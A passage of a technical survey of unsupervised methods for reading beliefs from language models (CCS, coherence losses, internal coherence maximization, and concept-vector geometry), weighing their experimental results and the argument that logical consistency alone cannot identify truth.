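
Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten data sets. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these. At the time, it was surprising that a probe trained without labels could beat the model's own answers at all. However, much of its four-point lead comes from T5, and it trails the probe trained with labels by three times that margin.

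Other results suggest that what CCS found was not specific to one data set. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks. In one test with reviews, the researchers placed the answer in the middle of the text, so the model's final output should contain little information about it. CCS still reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for the output.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrong answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the strange format may have confused the model's output more than the falsehoods did. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

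### Whether the consistency loss does the work

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tried replacing the loss and keeping the contrast pairs. One replacement was the first principal component, the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It involves no consistency term, and its accuracy averaged 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Even directions drawn at random averaged 63.9%. (Keeping the better of two opposite labelings guarantees at least 50%.)

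Some algebra explains why the loss matters so little. The final CCS answer is "yes" whenever p_yes is greater than p_no, which is the same as

w · (ã_yes − ã_no) > 0

Swapping the two activations changes the sign of the sum, whatever w is. So every direction, even a random one, gives opposite final answers for the two halves of a pair, and these answers automatically obey the rule for negation. Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs, which cancel most of what the two texts share and leave truth as one of the main differences.

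They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, the probe's outputs looked much more confident on UnifiedQA's encoder (the part that reads the text) than on its decoder (the part that writes the answer), but the probe was right 52.3% of the time on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. This weakens the case for using CCS to measure credences, though it can still classify statements decently. It also suggests that identifying truth through consistency will require rules that a random direction doesn't automatically satisfy.

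### Many related statements at once

Hess and Levine propose adding such rules. The earlier readings for Rex were 0.5 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal". If the probe gives the three negations 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, each contrast pair adds up to 1, so the CCS consistency term is zero. But the readings are incoherent, because "dog" and "cat" add up to more than "animal". A loss computed over all the statements together would penalise the probe for this.

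Their proposal is to train probes to minimise

loss = incoherence + indecisiveness

where incoherence is the distance from the readings to the nearest coherent credences. They prove that the original consistency term is the special case with two statements, E and its negation, when the distance is twice the squared difference. The proof is short. The nearest coherent credence in E is

p = (q_E + 1 − q_not-E) / 2

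For readings of 0.9 and 0.2, p is 0.85, and the nearest credence in the negation is 0.15. Each reading moves by 0.05, so the distance is 2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.01, the same as in the table above. The formula for p is also the average that Burns and colleagues use to answer a question, so CCS already corrects its readings to the nearest coherent pair.

The general version allows several probes as well as several statements. A researcher might train one probe at each of four layers and write each of the three statements about Rex in five ways. That makes 60 readings, and the loss measures how far they are from a single set of probabilities for dog, cat and animal. Probes that respond to wording or treat each statement separately would have a high loss. Ordinary training methods need a formula for how the incoherence changes with each reading, and Hess and Levine derive one.

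The indecisiveness term is harder to generalise, because with many statements there is no obvious counterpart to the smaller of two probabilities. One option is to penalise entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Another is to do without the term. If the distance is the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence and each probe's score has random noise with standard deviation S, then the expected incoherence of a statement and its negation is roughly

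S² p (1 − p) / 2

This is 0.125 S² for a credence of 0.5 but only about 0.005 S² for 0.99, so the loss already favours decisive probes. It does so because noise changes probabilities near 0 or 1 less than those in the middle. A probe can therefore reduce its measured incoherence by becoming extreme, even on questions where the model is unsure.

Hess and Levine's only experiment combines two ways of guessing a missing letter in an English word, using counts of three-letter sequences. For five-letter words, the combined guess was right about a third of the time. This shows how conflicting probabilities can be merged, but they tested nothing on a language model's activations, so the result is not evidence about whether the loss would lead a probe to a model's beliefs.

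### Internal coherence maximization

The most impressive results for unsupervised elicitation come from internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that doesn't use a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, 2025) describes how it searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are coherent according to the model's own probabilities. ICM gives a pre-trained model a claim followed by "I think this Claim is" and measures the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The prompt also includes other labelled claims as examples, so each label affects how probable the others are.

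The score of a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − conflicts

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from the rest. It is high when the labels seem to follow one concept that the model has learned. The last term counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the sum and this term.

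The logical checks are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem or factual question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
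3. If this creates a conflict, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for larger falls and later in the search.

The search accepts some bad changes, as in simulated annealing, which helps it escape a poor start. It can also revisit claims and correct their labels. On one test, accuracy dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

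Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced. The table compares its accuracy with that of CCS and of the same model trained on external labels. They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
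| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The outside labels were correct answers except in the third task, where they were crowd workers' judgments. People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the method recovered an ability there that human labels would have hidden. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

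In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's labels. The mistakes in ICM's labels therefore seem to follow the model's own idea of what is correct, as one would expect of a method that recovers beliefs rather than facts.

### What the logical checks contribute

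It would be easy to take ICM as a triumph for logical consistency, but most of the credit seems to belong elsewhere. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.) There are 16 ways to label the four claims as true or false. Requiring exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true leaves four. One favors honesty and correct code, one favors lying and hacking, and two are mixed. These four are equally consistent logically, but they differ in mutual predictability, because the first is much easier to predict for a model that has learned what "harmless" means.

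The checks also have little weight in the score. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so raising the probability of a single label from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50 × ln(0.9 / 0.8), or about 5.9, to the score. A contradictory pair subtracts only 2, if the formula counts it in both orders. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in the labels, so the search has a separate step for repairing them.

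The checks do protect against a trivial solution. If every claim has the label "True", each label is easy to predict from the others. When the researchers removed the checks, this happened almost every time on the task of comparing replies, so the checks were crucial there. On common misconceptions it happened rarely, and accuracy fell only moderately. The researchers conclude that the checks mostly make the results more reliable without raising the best accuracy, and that mutual predictability is the most important term. They suggest that mutual predictability may enforce subtler kinds of consistency that nobody has written down as rules.

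That may well be right, but it differs from the original argument, which was that truth stands out because it obeys logic. ICM succeeds mainly because the model already has a concept that fits the task, and the labels come to match that concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. ICM's large lead over CCS also doesn't isolate the effect of mutual predictability, because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on ICM's labels, while CCS trains only a small probe.

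### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein give coherence a smaller job, as just one of their four standards for a belief.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and largely false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The standard applies only to settled questions, much as someone learning to interpret an unknown language would start with remarks about rain and chairs rather than monetary policy.

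Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a direction stands for truth in statements about cities and for falsehood in statements about numbers, a researcher can't use it on a new subject. This is a practical requirement, and better tools could make it easier to meet.

Use requires the model's output to depend on the representation in the way that behaviour depends on belief. Suppose a model advises people to take an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the change is evidence of use.

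Coherence requires the readings to obey the laws of probability, at least approximately, and to stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning. The representation should also extend to combinations. If it gives a reading for "Paris is in France" and another for "Proust was a French author", it should give one for the two joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein offer three reasons for this standard:

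- The main theories of rational belief require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. If beliefs are to explain a model's success, they should come close to that ideal.
- A measurement should give the same result when someone takes it in a slightly different way. A reading that changes when "the cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "the dog is to the left of the cup" is a measurement of the sentence, not of a belief about the cup.
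- Coherence lets an interpreter treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If it seems to accept that seven is larger than two and to reject that two is at most seven, there is no good answer to the question of what it believes.

Unlike accuracy, coherence also applies to questions that nobody can answer. For example, a model's credence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and its credence that the number is odd should add up to 1. But Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, since other properties, such as what most Westerners believe, could satisfy much the same rules.

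By these standards, there is some evidence that CCS is accurate and, because it transfers between tasks, uniform. Its coherence covers only negation, and predicting the right answer from a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction. ICM produces accurate labels from the model's own predictions, but it is harder to assess because it doesn't locate a representation inside the model that a researcher could alter to test whether the model uses it.

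## The view that consistency cannot single out truth

Every dog and every cat is an animal, and nothing is both a dog and a cat. Under these rules, Rex could be a dog, a cat, another kind of animal, or not an animal at all. Only one of these four options is correct, and the rules don't determine which. More generally, an assignment of true and false to a set of statements is consistent exactly when it matches some possible world. Consistency constraints can therefore rule out only assignments that match no possible world, and the correct assignment is usually one of many that remain.

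A small example shows how far extra rules can help. "Paris is in France" is true and "whales are fish" is false. With their negations they make four sentences, which allow 16 combinations of labels. The rule for negation leaves four of these, including the correct one and its reverse. A conjunction of the kind that Burns and colleagues suggested breaks the tie between those two:

| Sentence | Correct labels | All labels reversed | True in a certain novel |
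|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | false | false |
| Paris is not in France | false | true | true |
| Whales are fish | false | true | true |
| Whales are not fish | true | false | false |
| Paris is in France and whales are fish | false | true | false |

The reversed column is inconsistent, because the conjunction is true but its first half is false. The last column is consistent, and would be correct in a novel in which Germany has annexed Paris and whales are fish. Adding more compound sentences wouldn't help, because the labels of the two basic statements determine the label of anything built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Four coherent labellings always remain, and with n unrelated statements there are 2ⁿ.

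"Believed by a given person" also passes every check, provided the person is consistent and has an opinion about every statement. A person with no opinion on whales believes neither "whales are fish" nor its negation, which breaks the rule that one of them must hold. A test on obscure subjects might therefore rule out the beliefs of many people and the contents of most novels, but it wouldn't rule out the beliefs of someone who is consistent and has an opinion about everything, but is wrong.

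This problem also arises for the coherence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it coheres with some specified set of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* traces the objection to Bertrand Russell in 1907. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of statements, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another. Defenders of the theory reply that only the set people believe counts, and nobody believes the set that includes the hanging. That reply doesn't help someone looking for a model's beliefs, because they would already need to know which set the model believes.

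Consistency could still be evidence of truth without being proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, some philosophers compare coherent beliefs to witnesses in court, whose agreement can support a verdict that no single testimony would. But agreement is persuasive only if the witnesses haven't coordinated their stories. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) adjusts a probe until its readings of a statement and its negation are consistent, so those readings are more like coordinated testimony.

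A probe can also detect only what the activations contain, and a model probably has no feature for a novel that nobody has written. So the dispute is about which other consistent features a model has and how easily a probe detects them.

### Properties that imitate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, suggest "believed by most people" and "true and commonly believed" as properties that a probe might find instead of truth. For any property P and statement x,

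Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

because the second possibility is the denial of the first. A probe could score x by the first probability and its negation by the second, and the two readings would always add up to 1. It would have to treat the two halves of a contrast pair differently, though. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to both halves, a little-known truth and its negation would both score near 0.

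Levinstein and Herrmann accept that checking all the laws of probability would eliminate some of these properties, but they think many would survive. A tester could catch "true and commonly believed", for example. A probe for it would accept "whales are mammals" but reject "whales are synapsids", which is true but obscure. Those answers are inconsistent because synapsids are a larger group that includes all mammals. A probe for "believed by a particular zoologist" would pass the same test.

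Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, using pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's mean activation to hide the difference. The probes had a hidden layer, which may have let them use differences that remained after this subtraction.

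### A theorem about arbitrary features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any way of dividing questions into two groups. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q on any basis, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

p_yes = h(q),  p_no = 1 − h(q)

The two readings add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question q with h(q). For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such probes, including the one that answers correctly, and they all have the same loss.

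A second theorem shows that any trained probe, even one whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1, can be turned into a probe that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss. The construction replaces both readings with 1 minus their value on each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. The proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original lowers the loss for readings near 0 but not for readings near 1. The corrected term uses the smallest of p_yes, p_no, 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no, which is 0.1 for both pairs.

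The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. If there are few questions compared with the number of entries in an activation, even a linear probe can usually produce almost any mix of answers with a loss close to zero. With more questions, it has to rely on features that the activations contain. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training then tends to find the most prominent feature, which depends on the prompt, the model and the training method. That feature may be truth, but the loss does not guarantee it.

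### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test this, they wrote prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of the unsupervised probes fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Probes based on principal components or clustering separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Many CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

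The added word's effect is surprising because both texts in a contrast pair end with the same word, so comparing them should cancel it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models also represent combinations of features. Activation along a direction for "positive" together with "Banana" would differ between the two texts, even though both contain the word "Banana".

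In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues had a character called Alice state a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of the T5 model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than tracking the opinion itself.

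In another test, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion but explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this effect on three newer models, and they generally found smaller effects from Alice's stated opinions too. The experiments show that probes can pick up a character's view, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model and method.

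Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to eliminate features like "Banana" but not features that represent the beliefs of simulated people. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are consistent, a feature that represents them will satisfy the new rules too. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because language models can represent a very large number of features. Their experiments don't show how many of these are truth-like.

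### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI have run into the same problem. Their systems use a neural network to detect concepts and then apply written rules to those concepts to reach an answer. The training data usually includes the right answers but no labels for the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system obeys the rules and gives the right answers using the wrong concepts. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might drive on with pedestrians in the road.

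Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting these shortcuts. Let g be the real combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network makes no visible mistake if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

In the driving example, there are four combinations of pedestrian and red light. When neither is present, the network has to output "neither", since any other output would stop the car. For each of the other three combinations, it can output any of the three, since they all mean "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings, and 26 of them are wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because all 27 already give the right stop-or-go answer in every situation. A truth probe trained only on consistency is even less constrained,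 because its training doesn't include the right answers.

### When the rules fix the concepts

A consistency test can't distinguish a "dog" probe from a "cat" probe. "Dog" and "cat" each imply "animal" and exclude each other, so swapping the two probes' names would leave their consistency score unchanged. Swapping "dog" and "animal" would lower the score, because every cat would then be labeled both "dog" and "cat", which breaks a rule.

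*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when this kind of ambiguity disappears, mainly in systems whose outputs and concepts match one to one. The rules fix the concepts if exactly one matching of outputs to concepts satisfies them all. In that case, no swap of two concepts can turn one valid matching into another, but ruling out such swaps doesn't guarantee that only one matching is valid. Suppose three outputs stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but the orders 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 are all valid.

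Whether the rules fix what each output stands for also depends on how they connect the outputs. If outputs a, b, c and d stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are a + d = 3 and b + c = 3, there are eight valid matchings. Either pair can take 0 and 3, leaving 1 and 2 for the other, and each pair can be in either order. But if three outputs stand for 2, 3 and 4, and the rules are a + b = 5 and a + c = 6, there is only one valid matching. If a is 3, c is also 3, which repeats a digit. If a is 4, b is 1, which isn't available. So a must be 2, which makes b 3 and c 4.

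No known simple condition guarantees a unique matching, and checking whether a matching is unique is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. The check can still be quick in practice. Takemura and colleagues ran a logic solver on eight benchmark tasks, and each took less than a second. The rules fixed the concepts in two tasks, left one alternative in two others, and left thousands in the remaining four, including two driving tasks that reached the search limit of 10,000. The full training data might exclude more alternatives, because the researchers used only small sets of constraints.

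A few labels can resolve the ambiguity. In the example with eight matchings, learning that a is 0 leaves two, and then learning that b is 1 leaves one. In general, choosing among m matchings of r concepts takes at least log_r(m) labels, rounded up, and at most one label for each output on which the matchings disagree. For truth, though, the main difficulty is finding out which possible world is actual.

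### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because most used data in which truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer. They built new data sets without these advantages and tested pre-trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

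The unsupervised methods included CCS, principal components and a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. The prompting method was a substitute for internal coherence maximization (ICM) that needs less compute and had similar accuracy in earlier work, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM. Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it to the harder task.

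To test the effect of prominent features other than truth, Canavan and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They added to the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. They hypothesize that the professor's opinion matters more because it is more prominent in the activations, but they didn't measure prominence separately.

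A similar effect appeared with real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This is more worrying than the "Banana" result because nobody had added anything to the statements.

Imbalanced training data had mixed effects. When all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and principal components did much worse than with a balanced set. When all the solutions were wrong, they did as well or better. The difference is puzzling because subtracting the mean activations should remove information about truth in both cases. Methods for spotting malicious sequences of computer commands did poorly when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The only one with an AUC above 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use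 the imbalanced data. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

For questions without an objective answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the mathematics solutions scores near the extremes and the political claims scores in the middle. They measured this with

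relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The result is close to 1 if the political scores cluster in the middle, and 0.5 if both kinds of score have the same distribution. Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 0.6 on relative confidence. The two kinds of text are very different, and some methods seemed to separate them by source, so this test is less realistic than the others. It does confirm that the CCS loss's preference for definite answers is a weakness in practice.

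### How much the remedies help

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each contrast pair and sorts the averages into clusters. It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation within each cluster, separately for the two halves of the pairs. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so averaging should cancel truth while preserving a shared word such as "Banana". The clusters should therefore reflect the distraction and leave the truth feature intact. The table shows average accuracy on the model Mistral-7B:

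| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |

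The improvement on random words is large. The last two rows test whether the method finds the same knowledge under different prompts. The claims include many common misconceptions, and the second prompt presents the answers as those of a careful professor. The professor prompt raised the accuracy of CCS by about 10 points with or without clustering, although the facts hadn't changed. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

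Canavan and colleagues also combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one would track truth. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the labelled number comparisons. On the political statements, only combinations of principal components produced labels that matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. They also trained a single probe jointly on the CCS loss and the labelled comparisons. Some of these combinations beat the simpler methods on particular tests, but none did so reliably.

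Labels are most useful where the candidate features disagree. If a model had 1,000 truth-like features, ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle identify the right one, since ten labels have 1,024 possible combinations. Labels on easy questions can rule out features that track political leaning or the contents of a novel. But "true" and "what experts believe" agree on every question that experts answer correctly, so correct labels from experts can't separate them. They differ only where the experts are wrong or have no opinion.

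## Do the directions of concept vectors encode inclusion and exclusion?

The tests described so far begin by running a model on statements, questions or pictures. If logical relations were angles between concept vectors, a researcher could skip that step and check whether "dog" implies "animal" by comparing their vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory in which inclusion appears as an angle.

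### A right angle for inclusion

The theory covers the last step of a language model, where the model converts its final activation into a probability for every token. Each token y has a fixed vector γ(y), its unembedding, and

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x. This formula leaves the angles open. Doubling one entry of every token vector and halving the same entry of every activation changes the angles but none of the probabilities, so Park and colleagues have to choose a scale. They use whitening, which shifts and rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions:

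g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average token vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. On this scale, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should have vectors at right angles.

Adding an "animal" vector to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat", because a vector that favoured dogs would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. Park and colleagues set each vector's length so that its dot product with the words for its concept equals its squared length.

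Three dimensions are enough for an example. Let the concept vectors be (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 1, 0) for "dog" and (2, 0, 1) for "cat". The following word vectors meet all the conditions:

| Word | Word vector | Dot product with "animal" | With "dog" | With "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| cat | (2, −4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| horse | (2, −4, −4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

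Adding the "animal" vector to an activation multiplies the odds of each animal word against "chair" by e⁴, or about 55, and does not change the odds between the animal words. The difference between the "dog" and "animal" vectors is (0, 1, 0), the direction that separates dogs from other animals. Adding the "animal" vector must not raise the odds of "dog" against other animals, so the vector must be perpendicular to this difference. It is, because the dot product of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is 0.

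The test's result depends on which concept is the parent. If "dog" were the parent of "animal", the cosine between the parent and the difference would be −0.45 instead of 0. The results differ because the vectors have different lengths, 2.24 for "dog" and 2 for "animal". If all the vectors had the same length, the result would be the same whichever concept was the parent.

Mutually exclusive concepts can have vectors that point in similar directions. The "dog" and "cat" vectors have a cosine of 0.8 because each contains the whole "animal" vector.

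For a set of alternatives, the theory predicts a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a line, moving along it couldn't make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammals and birds. In a triangle, moving towards "fish" at right angles to the side between "mammal" and "bird" leaves those odds unchanged. A model therefore needs a triangle to produce every combination of probabilities for the three. But any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, including "animal", "dog" and "cat" in the example, even though dogs and cats are animals.

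### The test on 957 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. Each concept had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, including the words for everything below it in WordNet's hierarchy, so "dog" was on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They computed each vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that gives the concept's words similar scores and separates them from the rest of the vocabulary.

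They first computed each concept's vector from 70% of its words and scored the other 30%, on a scale where a member of the concept should score 1 and other words 0. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the token vectors so that each word got another word's vector. The held-out words then scored about 0.

Another experiment added the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The change in log-odds is a dot product of fixed vectors and doesn't depend on the text, so the experiment measures the geometry again and isn't a separate test of the model's behaviour.

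The main test measured the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosine was close to 0 for real parents and far from 0 for randomly chosen ones. The comparison with random parents is easier to pass than it looks, because two vectors of equal length at right angles score −0.71. A child and parent that merely share words will therefore score closer to 0 than a random pair.

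The shuffled vectors also gave about 0, which Park and colleagues attribute to the overlapping word lists. Suppose an invented concept covers "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its invented parent covers those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Let the six word vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, and let each concept's vector be the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of child and parent is then 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6. The parent's squared length is also 6 × 1/36 = 1/6, so the difference between child and parent is exactly at right angles to the parent, even though the concepts are nonsense.

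To remove this effect, the researchers chose a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the parent's list no longer included all the child's words. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. This is close to the expected value for unrelated word vectors, which is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many. The real vectors probably avoid this shift because words for the same concept have similar vectors, so leaving some out hardly changes the result. This is good evidence that the vocabulary forms clusters within clusters, but a model could have such clusters without treating one concept as implying another.

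### Random concepts pass some of the tests

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated things such as toasters, penguins and submarines. The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices for the nonsense categories as for the animal categories. The animal categories still produced them when the researchers replaced the trained token vectors with random ones.

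In a space with many dimensions, random vectors easily produce both near-right angles and simplices. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, and two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, in magnitude, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Random points also form simplices, since three almost never lie on a line and four almost never lie in a plane.

Whitening adds to the effect. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the token vectors at right angles to each other, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. (Golechha and colleagues' example adds word vectors where it should average them, so the parent vector is not at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors. Averaging fixes this.) Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately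 there.

The objection concerned a 2024 workshop version of the theory. In an online reply, Kiho Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the team added the random-parent and shuffled controls. These answer only part of the objection. The published paper has no shuffled control for the simplex plots, so they remain weak evidence. The two-dimensional plots of "animal" and "mammal" are no stronger. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the mammal words help to define the "animal" direction, so they are bound to score high on it. The right-angle test on complete word lists doesn't support the theory either, because shuffled vectors pass it. The tests on held-out words and on separate 70% samples still support it, because shuffled vectors fail both.

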